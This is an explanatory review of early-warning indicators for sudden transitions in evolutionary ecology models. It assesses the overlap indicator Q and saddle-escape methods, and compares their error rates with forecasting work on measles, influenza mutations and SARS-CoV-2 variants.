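Cairoli and colleagues first identify the quiet state by averaging the number of individuals of each type over 100 generations. This gives a list n* with one entry for each possible type. They then check whether n* is nearly stationary, meaning that the model's average rules would leave it almost unchanged. If it is not, they average the next 100 generations and check again.

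They use this average because they cannot solve the equations for the exact resting points, which involve hundreds of unknowns. Q has no reference state until the first acceptable window ends, so a transition in the first 100 generations of a metastable state comes without any forecast, a drawback they do not discuss. Short states should be common, since the lengths of metastable states roughly follow a power law.

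The next ingredient is a set of mean-field equations, which replace each random event by its average effect. In one time step, the expected change in type *i* of the Tangled Nature model is

Δn_i = (1/N) [ (p_i(2p₀ − 1) − p_kill) n_i + 2 Σ_j p_j m(j→i) n_j ]

where p_i is the reproduction probability of type *i*. The first part is the type's own balance of births and deaths. The sum runs over all other types and counts mutants that arrive from them, with m(j→i) the probability that a copy of *j* mutates into *i*. If the two types differ in *d* genes, that probability is p_mut^d (1 − p_mut)^(L−d). The factor 2 is there because each reproduction yields two copies. Piovani and colleagues omit it in some of their equations, a small difference when mutations are rare.

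Differentiating these equations at n* gives the stability matrix M. An extra individual of type *j* affects type *i* in two ways. It may produce mutants of type *i*, and it changes the reproduction probability of every type it interacts with, including those that supply mutants to *i*.

The matrix has a row and a column for every possible type, including those with no members. For an absent type *i*, rare mutations aside, the relevant growth rate is simply

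p_i(2p₀ − 1) − p_kill

where p_i is the reproduction probability that the type would have if one individual of it appeared in the present community. If this number is positive, the type can invade.

The size of the matrix limits the method. With eight genes the matrix has 65,536 entries, and a standard numerical routine finds its eigenvalues quickly. Hall and colleagues use 20 genes, as do Marchetti and Jensen, and with that many the matrix would have about a trillion entries.

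The accuracy of the mean-field equations depends on how well their averages represent the system. Piovani and colleagues checked the equations by comparing the sizes of the actual and predicted changes. In the replicator model, the prediction looked like a smoothed version of the simulation. In the Tangled Nature model, the two differed more clearly, as expected, since every event in that model is random. Cairoli and colleagues found that the equations still follow the model's slow changes.

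### Computing Q

Once M is available, its eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues are the unstable directions. At each later moment the observer subtracts the quiet state from the current population to get the deviation δn = n(t) − n*. The size of this deviation is the distance discussed above. Its overlap with an unstable direction *e* is the scalar product: multiply each type's deviation by that type's entry in *e* and add the results. Piovani and colleagues define

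Q = max |δn · e|

where the maximum is over all unstable directions, each with length one. Q is close to zero when the population has not moved along any unstable direction, however large its deviation is otherwise.

Jensen's review describes a simpler version that uses only the overlap with the most unstable direction. Taking the maximum overlap over all unstable directions seems better, because the first mutant to arrive may not be the one that could grow fastest.

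In their 2014 definition, Cairoli and colleagues also multiply each overlap by e^λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of that direction, before taking the maximum. Q then estimates how large the deviation will be one unit of time later. The factor can change which direction determines Q. Suppose the population has moved 0.010 along a direction with λ = 0.1 and 0.009 along one with λ = 0.5. The unweighted Q is 0.010 and comes from the slower-growing direction, while the weighted Q is 0.015 and comes from the faster-growing one.

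For a single rare invader in the Tangled Nature model, the weighted and unweighted values differ only moderately. With the parameters of Diaz-Ruelas and colleagues, even a mutant that reproduced at every opportunity would grow by a factor of only about 1.8 per generation, so the weighted value is at most about 1.8 times the unweighted one if time is measured in generations. If time is measured in single time steps, the two values are almost equal. An alarm threshold chosen for one definition is still not quite right for the other.

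The values of Q and its thresholds also depend on the model's units. In the Tangled Nature model, Q counts individuals, and Piovani and colleagues use thresholds of 20 or 30. In the replicator model, Q measures shares, and they use a threshold of 0.01.

They also suggest a more concrete reading, in which the large entries of an unstable direction identify particular types, which they call dangerous nodes of the interaction network, and Q measures activity on those nodes. In the runs they plot for both models, Q is essentially zero during the quiet period and increases sharply after one new mutant enters.

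Cairoli and colleagues keep n* and M fixed until the population leaves the state, then wait for a new quiet period and start again. If the core slowly shifts during a long quiet period, both become outdated, so the deviation includes that shift and the list of dangerous types may no longer be correct.

### An example with three types

The calculation is short for an invented replicator population with three types, A, B and C. A and B each have a payoff of 1 against the other. C has a payoff of 0.9 against A and 0.5 against B. All other payoffs are zero, so C gains from A and B but they gain nothing from C.

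Suppose the residents A and B each make up half the population and C is absent. A and B each have a fitness of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and neither share changes. If C appeared, its fitness would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is 0.2 above the average.

Differentiating the replicator equation, and leaving out the small mutation terms, gives M_ij = n_i (J_ij − Σ_k (J_jk + J_kj) n_k), plus h_i − h̄ on the diagonal. (Piovani and colleagues print the index *i* instead of *j* in the sum. Their version would let the shares drift away from a total of one.) For the state with half A and half B, the stability matrix is

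| Effect on | of extra A | of extra B | of extra C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 | −0.35 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The bottom row shows that only C can make C grow. The last column shows that C harms A and B by raising the average fitness to which the model compares them.

If A gains at B's expense, the deviation is proportional to (1, −1, 0). The matrix multiplies this deviation by −0.5, so it fades at rate 0.5. The matrix multiplies the deviation (−0.5, −0.5, 1), in which C gains equally from A and B, by 0.2, so it grows at rate 0.2. This is the unstable direction, and the state is therefore a saddle.

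Q requires a direction of length one, and dividing the list by its length, √1.5, gives (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). The next table follows two events. In the first, A gains three percentage points from B by chance. In the second, one per cent of A's share mutates into C, as in the model of Piovani and colleagues, and no further mutation follows.

| Event | Change in A, B and C | Distance from quiet state | Q |
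|---|---|---|---|
| A gains three points from B | +0.030, −0.030, 0 | 0.042 | 0 |
| C arrives | −0.005, 0, +0.005 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Three steps after C arrives | −0.005, −0.004, +0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Twelve steps after C arrives | −0.021, −0.021, +0.042 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The chance exchange between A and B moves the population six times as far as the arrival of C does, but its overlap is exactly zero because the contributions from A and B cancel. C contributes as soon as it exists, and Q then grows by slightly less than 20 per cent per step. With the factor e^λ, the second value of Q would be 0.0075 instead of 0.0061.

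In their replicator model, Piovani and colleagues raise an alarm when Q rises above 0.01, and they define the start of the transition as the point when the distance rises above 0.05 and stays above it. In this example the alarm comes three steps after C arrives and nine steps before the transition starts. An alarm based on distance alone with a threshold of 0.01 could be just as early, but it would also go off whenever A and B exchanged a single percentage point.

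If C's payoffs were 0.5 against A and 0.3 against B, its fitness would be 0.4, below the average. The matrix would have no unstable direction, and Q would remain zero if C appeared, which would be correct because C would die out.

The example works neatly because the harmless and unstable directions are at right angles. They no longer are if the payoffs change so that A receives 0.6 from C, which means C helps A while still exploiting both residents. C's growth rate is still 0.2, and exchanges between A and B still fade at rate 0.5, but the unstable direction becomes (−0.29, −0.71, 1) before scaling, because C now displaces B much more than A.

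The same three-point exchange between A and B then gives Q = 0.0102, which is above the alarm threshold even though C does not exist. When C does arrive, Q is only 0.005. Here part of a harmless deviation contributes to the scalar product as if it were movement along the dangerous direction.

A standard remedy is to write the deviation as a sum of eigenvectors and use the coefficient of the unstable one. In both versions of the example, that coefficient is C's share, so exchanges between A and B do not affect it. The coefficient is also the quantity that grows at rate λ. It matches the scalar product only if the unstable direction is at right angles to all the others.

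Cairoli and colleagues report that the stable and unstable directions were orthogonal when they checked numerically in the Tangled Nature model. Orthogonality needs checking again for each new model, because asymmetric interactions generally produce non-orthogonal eigenvectors. The problem may be rare in practice, since Piovani and colleagues recorded no false alarms in their replicator runs.

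## How often does the overlap indicator raise false alarms or miss a transition?

The largest test of the overlap indicator covered 13,000 simulated transitions in the Tangled Nature model. Cairoli and colleagues reported in 2014 that the indicator forecast 85–87 per cent of them and missed the other 13–15 per cent. They describe false signals as rare but give no rate. In the follow-up, Piovani and colleagues measured both missed transitions and false alarms. Their false-alarm figures depend heavily on how they counted alarms and which of the two models they used.

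### The 2014 test

Cairoli and colleagues define a transition as starting when the population's distance from its quiet state rises above 150 individuals and stays above it for at least ten generations. They chose 150 because fluctuations within quiet periods rarely exceed it. The distance crosses 150 if, for example, one type loses 107 members and another gains 107. If the population leaves its quiet state but returns after nine generations, this doesn't count as a transition, and an alarm raised beforehand counts as false.

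They then plotted Q against the distance at fixed numbers of generations before each transition began. Well before the transition, Q was close to zero even when the distance was fairly large. From about five generations before, a noticeable share of the populations had a Q above 10, while the distance was usually still within its normal range. Q therefore contained information that the distance did not yet show.

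The plots also support the claim that false signals are rare, since Q was seldom high in the quiet generations they cover. But even a small chance of a false alarm per generation can produce many of them over a long quiet period.

With 13,000 transitions, the sampling error on the success rate is about 0.3 percentage points. The definition of success is a larger source of uncertainty. Cairoli and colleagues do not state the alarm threshold they used to get the 85–87 per cent success rate, or how early an alarm had to come to count, so some of the successes may have come too late to be useful.

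In his 2018 review, Jensen gives the success rate as 80 per cent. He does not explain the difference, but some of it may come from his simpler version of Q, which follows only the most unstable direction.

The test was more informative than most at the time, even without a false-alarm rate. Boettiger and Hastings had complained two years earlier that proposals for early-warning methods rarely included expected error rates.

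### Why Q misses some transitions

Q cannot detect a population that leaves along a stable direction. To see how often this happens, Cairoli and colleagues identified the eigenvector that overlapped most with the deviation at the start of each transition. In about 17 per cent of cases, that eigenvector's eigenvalue was negative but close to zero, so the population left along a direction in which, according to the matrix, it should slowly have come back.

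Weakly stable directions are risky because chance disturbances fade slowly along them and so accumulate. For small random fluctuations around a stable state, the typical deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the recovery rate. Given the same noise, a population therefore deviates about three times as far along a direction that recovers at a rate of 0.01 per generation as along one that recovers at 0.1. If it moves far enough from the stable state, the linear approximation behind the matrix no longer holds, and the population may not return.

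The 17 per cent is slightly more than the 13–15 per cent of transitions that Q missed. This is possible because a deviation can overlap most with a stable direction and still overlap enough with an unstable one to raise an alarm.

Cairoli and colleagues attribute the misses to chance alone, but estimation error could also contribute. The eigenvalues are estimates because the quiet state is an average over 100 noisy generations and the matrix replaces random events by their averages. An unstable direction whose true eigenvalue is slightly positive can therefore have a slightly negative estimate, and Q would then leave that direction out.

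Piovani and colleagues found that the share of missed transitions rose in both models when they increased the randomness. They picture the quiet state as a low point in a hilly landscape, where unstable directions lead downhill and noise sometimes pushes the population over a barrier. More noise would make these chance escapes more common, but it also makes the quiet state harder to estimate, and either effect could explain the extra misses. A longer averaging window might distinguish the two, because it would reduce estimation error without making chance escapes rarer.

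Including weakly stable directions in Q would catch some of the missed transitions, but it would also increase false alarms, because a healthy population also wanders furthest along these directions. Cairoli and colleagues did not test how many extra false alarms would come with each extra detection.

### Errors at different alarm thresholds

Piovani and colleagues count a false alarm when Q rises above the alarm threshold and falls back below it before any transition. They count a missed transition when Q stays below the threshold until the state ends. For a range of thresholds, they plot the fraction of transitions missed and the fraction preceded by false alarms.

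In the Tangled Nature model, raising the threshold reduced false alarms but increased misses. In the replicator model, it also increased misses, but the indicator gave no false alarms at any threshold tested.

These definitions favor the indicator because they set no time limit on an alarm that stays on. For example, a mutant might spread to 40 individuals, settle there as a minor member of the community, and keep Q above the threshold for 500 generations until something unrelated destroys the state. This transition counts as forecast, with no false alarm, because Q never fell back below the threshold.

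The definition of a miss has a similar gap. It requires Q to stay below the threshold throughout, so it does not count a miss if Q crosses the threshold briefly and the state ends 300 generations later without a new alarm. The early crossing counts as a false alarm, but the fraction of missed transitions comes out too low. Piovani and colleagues do not report how often either case occurred.

### Why one model produced no false alarms

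The two models differ in what happens to a favoured mutant while it is rare. In the Tangled Nature model it begins as one individual, which may die before it reproduces. Billiard, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutant invasion in stochastic individual-based models with cyclic resident dynamics*, derive the probability that such a mutant establishes itself. When its birth rate *b* and death rate *d* are constant, their result reduces to

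1 − d/b

A mutant that gives birth at rate 1.5 and dies at rate 1 succeeds only one time in three, regardless of population size.

The same reasoning applies to the Tangled Nature model, with losses to mutation included. If *r* is the chance that a type loses a member divided by the chance that it gains one, a type with *m* members eventually dies out with probability r^m. The table uses the parameters of Diaz-Ruelas and colleagues. All three mutants in it are favoured, because each reproduces on more than 63 per cent of turns, the rate a type needs to hold steady.

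| Chance of reproducing per turn | Dies out from 1 member | From 10 members | From 20 members | From 30 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 65% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Even a mutant that reproduces at every opportunity fails to establish itself about two times in three, and each failure temporarily raises Q. When an unstable direction consists mainly of one mutant type, Q is roughly the number of that type's members, so an alarm threshold of one or two individuals would give mostly false alarms. Once Q reaches the thresholds of 20 or 30 that Piovani and colleagues use, only mutants with a slight advantage still fail often, so false alarms become less common as the threshold rises.

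The table also suggests that chance extinction causes few of the false alarms that remain at those thresholds. Others could come from ordinary fluctuations among the residents that overlap with an unstable direction, or from mutants whose advantage disappears as they spread. The calculation depends on the assumption that the community around the mutant stays the same. In Billiard and colleagues' examples, where resident populations rise and fall in regular cycles, the probability of establishment varied over the cycle by a factor of 2 to 600. Tangled Nature communities fluctuate irregularly during quiet periods, and a mutant favoured at one moment may not be favoured twenty generations later.

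The replicator model has no individuals, and a strategy's only random loss is the small share it sometimes passes on by mutation. A strategy whose fitness is 0.05 above average grows by at least about 4 per cent in every step, however rare it is. Favoured mutants fail only if they start below the extinction threshold of 0.001, and those mutants never come near the alarm threshold of 0.01. Any favoured strategy that reaches 0.01 will almost certainly keep growing unless other strategies change its payoffs.

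Piovani and colleagues similarly explain that once a mutation has moved the population along an unstable direction, exponential growth takes over, and the noise would have to oppose it at every step to stop it. They note that this reasoning applies less well to the Tangled Nature model, where every event is random.

Q therefore raises no false alarms in the replicator model mostly because of how that model treats rare strategies, so the result is weak evidence of how Q would perform in a living population. As Bovier and Kraut (2026) explain in *Stochastic individual-based models*, a large population follows a deterministic equation if a type's advantage is much greater than one divided by the population size. But that equation describes the share of a type that is already common, and a new mutant is a single individual however large the population is.

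Large populations can give earlier warning. An alarm at thirty members would be about equally reliable in a population of 1,000 and in one of a million, but it would come much earlier relative to the takeover in the larger one, where thirty individuals are 0.003 per cent of the population rather than 3 per cent. This would work only if someone could count so few individuals.

### Forecasts with wrong interaction strengths

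To simulate imperfect knowledge of the interactions, Piovani and colleagues added a random error to every entry of the interaction table before calculating the stability matrix. The simulated population still followed the true strengths, which lie between −1 and 1. With an error size σ below 0.2 and an alarm threshold of 30, they still forecast about 70 per cent of transitions in the Tangled Nature model, with under 20 per cent false alarms. The replicator model gave very similar results.

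They call σ the variance of the error, which would make the typical error about 0.45 when σ is 0.2. But in their conclusion they mention a 10 per cent inaccuracy, and an error of 0.2 is 10 per cent of the range from −1 to 1. So σ is probably the standard deviation, in which case the errors they tested were smaller than the word "variance" implies.

Even so, the result is surprisingly good, given that the Tangled Nature model multiplies the average interaction, and any errors in it, by k = 40. In a core of five equally common types, each affected by the other four, independent errors of 0.2 would typically shift a type's weight function by 40 × 0.2 × √4 / 5 = 3.2. A resident that really reproduces on 63 per cent of its turns would then appear to reproduce on about 98 per cent or about 6 per cent of them, depending on the direction of the errors.

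A matrix with errors of this size would probably classify some residents as unstable directions. Ordinary fluctuations in their numbers would then feed into Q and would likely cause many false alarms. The reported rate may be low because a Q that stays above the threshold until the state ends counts as a successful forecast, or because the interactions in the simulation were weaker than the printed value of *k* implies. Piovani and colleagues do not discuss this, and a repeat of the test should record how long each alarm lasted.

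The precision cannot be calculated from the 70 per cent and the 20 per cent alone, because both are shares of transitions rather than alarms. Out of 100 transitions, about 70 were forecast and fewer than 20 had a false alarm beforehand. If there was exactly one false alarm each time, the precision was at least 78 per cent. If there were three each time, it could have been as low as 54 per cent.

The test also covers only one kind of uncertainty about interaction strengths. Every pair of types had an estimate with the same typical error, even pairs in which one type did not exist yet, for which a field biologist would have no estimate. The errors were also independent, so they partly cancel when averaged over several residents, which would not happen with a method that overestimated every interaction.

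### What the error rates leave out

The false-alarm figures are per transition, so they depend on how long the quiet periods last, and Marchetti and Jensen note that these periods lengthen as evolution proceeds. If Q gave one false alarm per 5,000 quiet generations, there would be 20 false alarms per 100 transitions when quiet periods averaged 1,000 generations, and 100 when they averaged 5,000. Piovani and colleagues do not report the number of quiet generations, so readers cannot convert their figures into a rate that applies to other runs.

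The published results do not come from a single alarm rule. For the Tangled Nature model, Piovani and colleagues report warning times at a threshold of 20, but the effect of wrong interaction strengths at a threshold of 30. Cairoli and colleagues use the version of Q that weights each direction by its growth, and give no threshold. Combining the warning time from one result with the error rate from another would therefore mix different alarm rules. Piovani and colleagues chose thresholds by comparing false alarms with misses, and do not mention testing the chosen threshold on a separate set of runs.

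Neither study compares Q with a simple alarm that uses only the distance from the quiet state and requires no knowledge of the interactions. The 2014 plots show that Q often rises while the distance is still below 150, but a distance alarm could use a lower threshold, such as 100. A fair comparison would adjust both alarms to give the same number of false alarms per quiet generation, then count the transitions each one caught. Q would probably do better, since it responded little to large harmless fluctuations, but whether that justifies estimating a whole interaction table depends on how much better it does.

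The error rates also leave out states too short for the 100-generation averaging window. If half of all states were that short, a success rate of 86 per cent on the rest would mean Q forecast only 43 per cent of all transitions. Neither study reports how many states were too short. A shorter window would cover more of these short states but make the estimate of the quiet state noisier.

Finally, Piovani and colleagues used only 256 possible types or strategies. With eight genes, a type has 8 neighbours one mutation away and 28 two mutations away. With the 20 genes that Marchetti and Jensen use, those numbers rise to 20 and 190. A larger space contains more types that could invade, so the matrix has more unstable directions, and a harmless fluctuation has more chances to overlap with one of them. The full matrix would be too large to handle, but one could limit it to types within two mutations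 of the core. Five core types would give about 1,050 types, which is easily manageable, but the indicator would miss any invader that arises further away.

Small type spaces also restrict which part of evolution the tests cover. According to Jensen, a model with 10 genes stops switching between states after roughly 100,000 generations, while one with 20 genes keeps switching even in the longest practical simulations. If an eight-gene model stops at least as early, a large sample of transitions must come from many fairly short runs. Q may perform differently in communities that have had much longer to adapt.

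No other group appears to have replicated these error rates. Piovani's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Analysing and forecasting transitions in complex systems*, which Jensen supervised, covers the same indicator and the same two models. Piovani and colleagues said their next step was to use real data, including high-frequency financial series, but no published test of Q on such data seems to have followed. In 2018 Jensen wrote that the method needed further development before practical use because the equations it requires are often unavailable. In 2025 Marchetti and Jensen measured the stability of Tangled Nature communities with network entropy, diversity and clustering instead of Q.

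## Can a warning be given without knowing how the types interact?

Calculating the overlap indicator Q requires knowing the strength of every interaction, including those with types that do not exist yet. Piovani and colleagues and Kuehn and colleagues have proposed indicators that avoid at least part of this requirement. The observer waits until a departure has begun and tries to recognise it early, instead of listing the dangers in advance. This idea can be tested on influenza and SARS-CoV-2, because laboratories have sequenced both viruses often enough to show which new types spread and which failed.

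### Watching newcomers

Piovani and colleagues begin with the stability matrix of the common types. During a quiet period, all its eigenvalues are negative. The observer ignores rare types until one passes a size threshold, then recalculates the matrix with that type included. If the new matrix has a positive eigenvalue, the observer raises an alarm.

With five common types and one newcomer, the matrix has 36 entries instead of the 65,536 in the eight-gene Tangled Nature model. The observer still has to know how the newcomer and the residents affect one another, although Piovani and colleagues describe the method as using only directly observable quantities. That description better fits the simpler rule of watching for rare new types that suddenly grow fast, which requires no matrix. They suggest this rule in their conclusion, and Jensen repeats it in his review.

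The simpler rule works without the matrix because the eigenvalue that a rare newcomer adds is just its growth rate in the present community. In the earlier three-type example, C had an eigenvalue of 0.2 and its share grew by slightly less than 20 per cent per step, so anyone who counted C in successive steps could have estimated the eigenvalue without knowing the payoffs. The matrix helps mainly when the counts are too small to distinguish a real advantage from luck.

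Neither version can predict whether a growing newcomer will overturn the community. A positive eigenvalue means that the newcomer tends to increase from its present level. The newcomer might then displace the core types, or settle at 3 per cent of the population and leave the rest of the community much as it was.

The published evidence for the procedure is thin. Piovani and colleagues plot runs of both their models with the alarms marked. In the Tangled Nature run, the total population changes markedly after each alarm. In the replicator run, a new strategy gains share after each alarm and eventually ends the stable configuration. They report that a "preliminary analysis" found an accuracy similar to Q's, but give no size threshold, number of transitions or error counts. They said further work was under way, but no publication with those figures seems to have followed.

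A rule based on size alone could plausibly be about as accurate as one based on Q, because Q roughly counts the members of a single invading type. With a threshold of 20, both rules would give alarms at about the same time. But Q counts only mutants that the interaction matrix marks as dangerous, while the size rule would also respond to neutral mutants that reached 20 members by chance. Its false-alarm rate would depend on how often that happened.

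### Recognising a departure from a saddle

Kuehn and colleagues address the same problem for any system that sits at a saddle. Their argument that saddles are common has a more exact version than the one with an assumed 90 per cent probability. Suppose the entries of the stability matrix are independent random numbers with an average of zero. In a large matrix of this kind, about half the eigenvalues have positive real parts. Treating their signs as independent, a state with *n* variables is a saddle with probability

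1 − (1/2)^(n−1)

The formula puts the share of saddles at 50 per cent for two variables and 99.8 per cent for ten. It assumes that the effect of each type on itself also averages zero, so types do not generally limit their own growth. In most real populations they do, which shifts the eigenvalues towards stability, so the formula probably overstates how common saddles are.

A population can stay near a saddle for a long time because its departure starts from a very small deviation. A deviation that grows at rate λ takes time ln(κ/δ)/λ to go from size δ to size κ. At a rate of 0.2 per generation, a mutant takes about 46 generations to go from one in a million to one in a hundred. A survey rounded to whole percentages would show almost no change during that time.

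The saddle-escape indicator estimates the growth rate from the straight line that the logarithm of the distance follows during an escape. The observer takes the current value *x*(T) of some recorded quantity, measures its distance from each of *K* earlier values, and averages the logarithms of those distances:

d(T) = (1/K) Σ ln |x(T) − x(t_k)|

The observer repeats this at each new time T and fits a line to the recent values of *d*. The line slopes down while the population approaches the saddle, because the recorded quantity changes less and less. It slopes up once growth along an unstable direction dominates. The observer raises an alarm when the slope exceeds a threshold.

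In an invented example, a mutant starts at 0.1 per cent of the population and grows at a rate of 0.2 per generation. If the observer estimates this rate from the slope of the logarithm of the mutant's current share minus its starting share, the result is 0.26 between generations 5 and 10, 0.22 between generations 10 and 15, and 0.21 between generations 15 and 20. The estimate is too high at first and approaches the true value as the mutant passes 5 per cent.

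When moderate noise hides the straight line, Kuehn and colleagues suggest estimating the growth rate from the logarithm of the variance instead. If the noise is too strong, the system never gets close to the saddle, and they consider prediction impossible.

The saddle-escape method requires no interaction strengths, but the observer has to record a quantity that the departure from the saddle affects early. Jensen distinguishes the method, in which a fixed set of variables changes, from his Tangled Nature model, in which evolution creates new types. The difference is mathematically small, because one can treat an absent type as a variable equal to zero, but it matters in practice because an observer cannot choose to monitor a type that nobody has identified.

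### Two network models and measles

Kuehn and colleagues first tried the indicator on a simulated game of cooperation among 50,000 agents joined by 500,000 links. Two linked cooperators earn 0.6 each. When a defector is linked to a cooperator, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0.2. Two linked defectors earn nothing. At each step the program picks a link at random. With probability *p* it rewires the link, usually towards an agent with the more successful strategy. Otherwise, one of the two linked agents copies the other's strategy, and the more successful strategy is more likely to be copied.

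When rewiring is frequent, nearly everyone cooperates for long periods, until defection suddenly breaks out. The researchers slowly increased *p* during the run. The indicator fell along a line while cooperation was rising, then departed from that line at *p* ≈ 0.944 and again at *p* ≈ 0.957. They interpret these departures as warnings of the drops in cooperation. They assumed that an escape would occur and looked only for the break in the line. They did not set an alarm threshold for this example or count errors.

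Their second model is an epidemic on a network of 100,000 nodes and a million links. Healthy nodes replace their links to infected nodes with links to other healthy ones, and do so more often as the infection spreads. The number of infected nodes repeatedly rises to a sharp peak, and the indicator rises before the peaks. It rises much earlier when calculated from the number of links between healthy and infected nodes than from the number of infected nodes. The choice of what to monitor can therefore matter as much as the formula. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, similarly found that a few well-chosen nodes can give as good a warning as the whole network, although they studied gradual environmental change rather than newcomers.

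Only the third test used real data and counted errors. The data were measles cases reported every two weeks in 60 UK cities from 1944 to 1966. For each city, Kuehn and colleagues estimated the slope over a recent window of data and raised an alarm if it exceeded a threshold. An alarm counted as correct if the number of infected people passed a tenth of the city's largest outbreak within the next five reports, or about two and a half months. They repeated the test with a five-month horizon.

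Averaged over the cities, the ROC curves for both horizons were above the diagonal, so the indicator did better than chance. They were still far from the top left corner, which represents perfect prediction, and the researchers call for substantial further work. Short windows give noisy slopes and so more false alarms, while long windows are dominated by the earlier decline towards the saddle and produce few correct predictions.

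Chance is also a weak benchmark for measles, which returned in regular cycles in large cities. A forecast based only on the time since the last epidemic would have beaten chance, but the study does not include that comparison. The scoring rule, as stated, doesn't exclude alarms raised when an outbreak is already under way, which are easy to get right. Measles was an established disease throughout these years, so the test provides little evidence of how well the indicator would detect a new type produced by evolution.

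### How often do rising influenza mutations take over?

Influenza viruses constantly acquire new mutations, and some replace the older version of the protein worldwide. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021) followed new mutations in the virus's two main surface proteins. They used tens of thousands of sequences of the H3N2 subtype from 2000 onwards and of the H1N1 subtype that began circulating in 2009. They considered only mutations that had been absent and then rose in frequency, the newcomers that Piovani and colleagues recommend watching. Because they included mutations that failed to replace the older version, their data can also be used to count false alarms.

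One study found 120 H3N2 mutations that had risen to around 30 per cent of sequences. Their average frequency then stayed flat, whereas most should have kept rising if growth were a reliable sign of advantage. Two months later, about as many had fallen as had risen. Of the H3N2 mutations that passed 25 per cent, 40 per cent had disappeared within a year.

The probability that an H3N2 mutation eventually took over was about equal to its current frequency, as expected if chance alone decided. An alarm raised whenever a new mutation reached 30 per cent would therefore have a precision of about 30 per cent. A 50 per cent threshold would raise the precision to about 50 per cent, but by then the mutation would be halfway to replacing its rival. H1N1 mutations were moderately more likely to take over than their current frequency implied, and the 89 at around 30 per cent continued to rise slightly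 on average.

The researchers tested whether other features predicted which mutations would take over. Mutations that had arisen independently more than once took over somewhat more often, as did those at positions where three or more variants had competed. Mutations at seven sites known to be important for escaping antibodies also took over more often than expected by chance, but longer lists of such sites gave no clear improvement. A measure of how densely a mutation's branch of the family tree was splitting, which forecasters had used as a sign of fitness, had almost no predictive value.

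In simulations where the environment rarely changed, by contrast, rising mutations almost always took over. The simulated virus became as unpredictable as H1N1 only when the researchers changed which mutations were favoured about 40 times during a typical takeover. They suggest that an H3N2 mutation's advantage may disappear quickly, because competing variants catch up or because the mutation helps the virus escape immunity in only some people.

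This makes it hard to extend the newcomer alarm from models to nature. Interaction strengths in the Tangled Nature model never change, so a newcomer keeps its advantage until the mix of types around it shifts, whereas an influenza mutation can lose its advantage while it is still spreading. The comparison isn't exact, because the study follows single mutations rather than whole types, and a mutation can rise because of other changes in the same virus. But an observer of a real population faces the same ambiguity about what a rise means.

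Laboratory measurements do not reliably identify which variants will spread either. The Bedford Lab's seasonal influenza report (2026) describes a group of viruses that differ most from older strains in tests with ferret antibodies. One branch shares a key substitution with this group but has remained rare.

### SARS-CoV-2 variants

SARS-CoV-2 has had several complete takeovers, in which one variant replaced another within months. The standard forecasting method is close to the newcomer rule. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* defines the relative fitness of two variants as the difference between their growth rates, which determines how their shares change. If this difference stays constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the two variants' counts follows a straight line, much like the saddle-escape indicator. Changes in the amount of testing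 that affect both variants equally cancel out in the ratio.

*On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Qin, 2026) examines five successive variant takeovers in Europe, from Alpha to Omicron BA.5. It fits the slope of the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two variants over 21-day windows, and treats a sustained slope above 0.005 per day as a signal. At that rate the ratio doubles every 60 days. The signal came 43 to 65 days before the new variant reached half of all sequences, 55 days on average. The sign of the slope correctly predicted the eventual winner on 418 of 440 days (95 per cent).

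Those figures are less impressive than they look because Qin chose five variants that had won, so a rule that always predicted victory for the newcomer would have been right on all 440 days. The study has no comparable set of variants that grew for a while and then failed, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. The threshold also seems low. Qin compared nine pairs of closely related sub-lineages, which one would expect to grow at similar rates. Six pairs had small but statistically significant differences, with averages between about 0.002 and 0.010, so some were above the alarm threshold.

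The growth rate of a new type also depends on the population it enters. Omicron BA.2 grew faster than BA.1 in all 11 countries that Qin examined, but the slope was 0.041 in the UK and 0.013 in India. Starting from 1 per cent of sequences, BA.2 would need about 49 days to reach half at the UK rate and about 154 days at the Indian rate. Qin suggests that differences in immunity are the likely reason. A growth rate measured in one place can therefore indicate the direction of change elsewhere, but it does not reliably predict the speed.

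A stricter test uses only the information that forecasters had at the time. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) ran this test for eight countries in 2022. For two dates in each month, the study reconstructed which sequences had already reached the database, fitted several growth-rate models and forecast each variant's share 30 days ahead. It compared the models with a simple rule that carries forward the latest available weekly average. The table gives results for five of the countries, with errors in percentage points.

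| Country | Sequences collected in 2022 | Median error, simplest growth model | Mean error, simplest growth model | Mean error, no-growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.0 million | 0.7 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 million | 0.7 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| South Africa | 16,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| Vietnam | 6,000 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 33.2 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2,300 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 38.6 |

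The growth model more than halved the mean error in every country in the table, so recent growth does help predict the next month. The mean error was much larger than the median because most forecasts were almost exact and a few were badly wrong, and those few matter most to someone who wants warning of a takeover. In the first one to three weeks after a variant appeared, its estimated growth advantage changed sharply from one analysis to the next, and Abousamra and colleagues expect forecasts to be less accurate in that period. The models were also overconfident. In the most heavily sequenced countries, ranges meant to contain 95 per cent of outcomes contained fewer than half.

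SARS-CoV-2 therefore looks more predictable than H3N2 influenza, but part of the contrast comes from how researchers chose their cases. The influenza study followed every rising mutation, while the SARS-CoV-2 forecasts covered seven major variant groups that circulated in 2022 and were already common enough for scientists to have named them.

The most recent real-time test had a similar restriction. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated weekly predictions from five models between October 2024 and June 2025, each covering the past month and the next ten days. A variant group got its own forecast only if it had made up at least 1 per cent of US sequences in any of the three preceding weeks. The organisers chose not to ask for predictions of new groups because they consider the emergence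 of such groups highly random.

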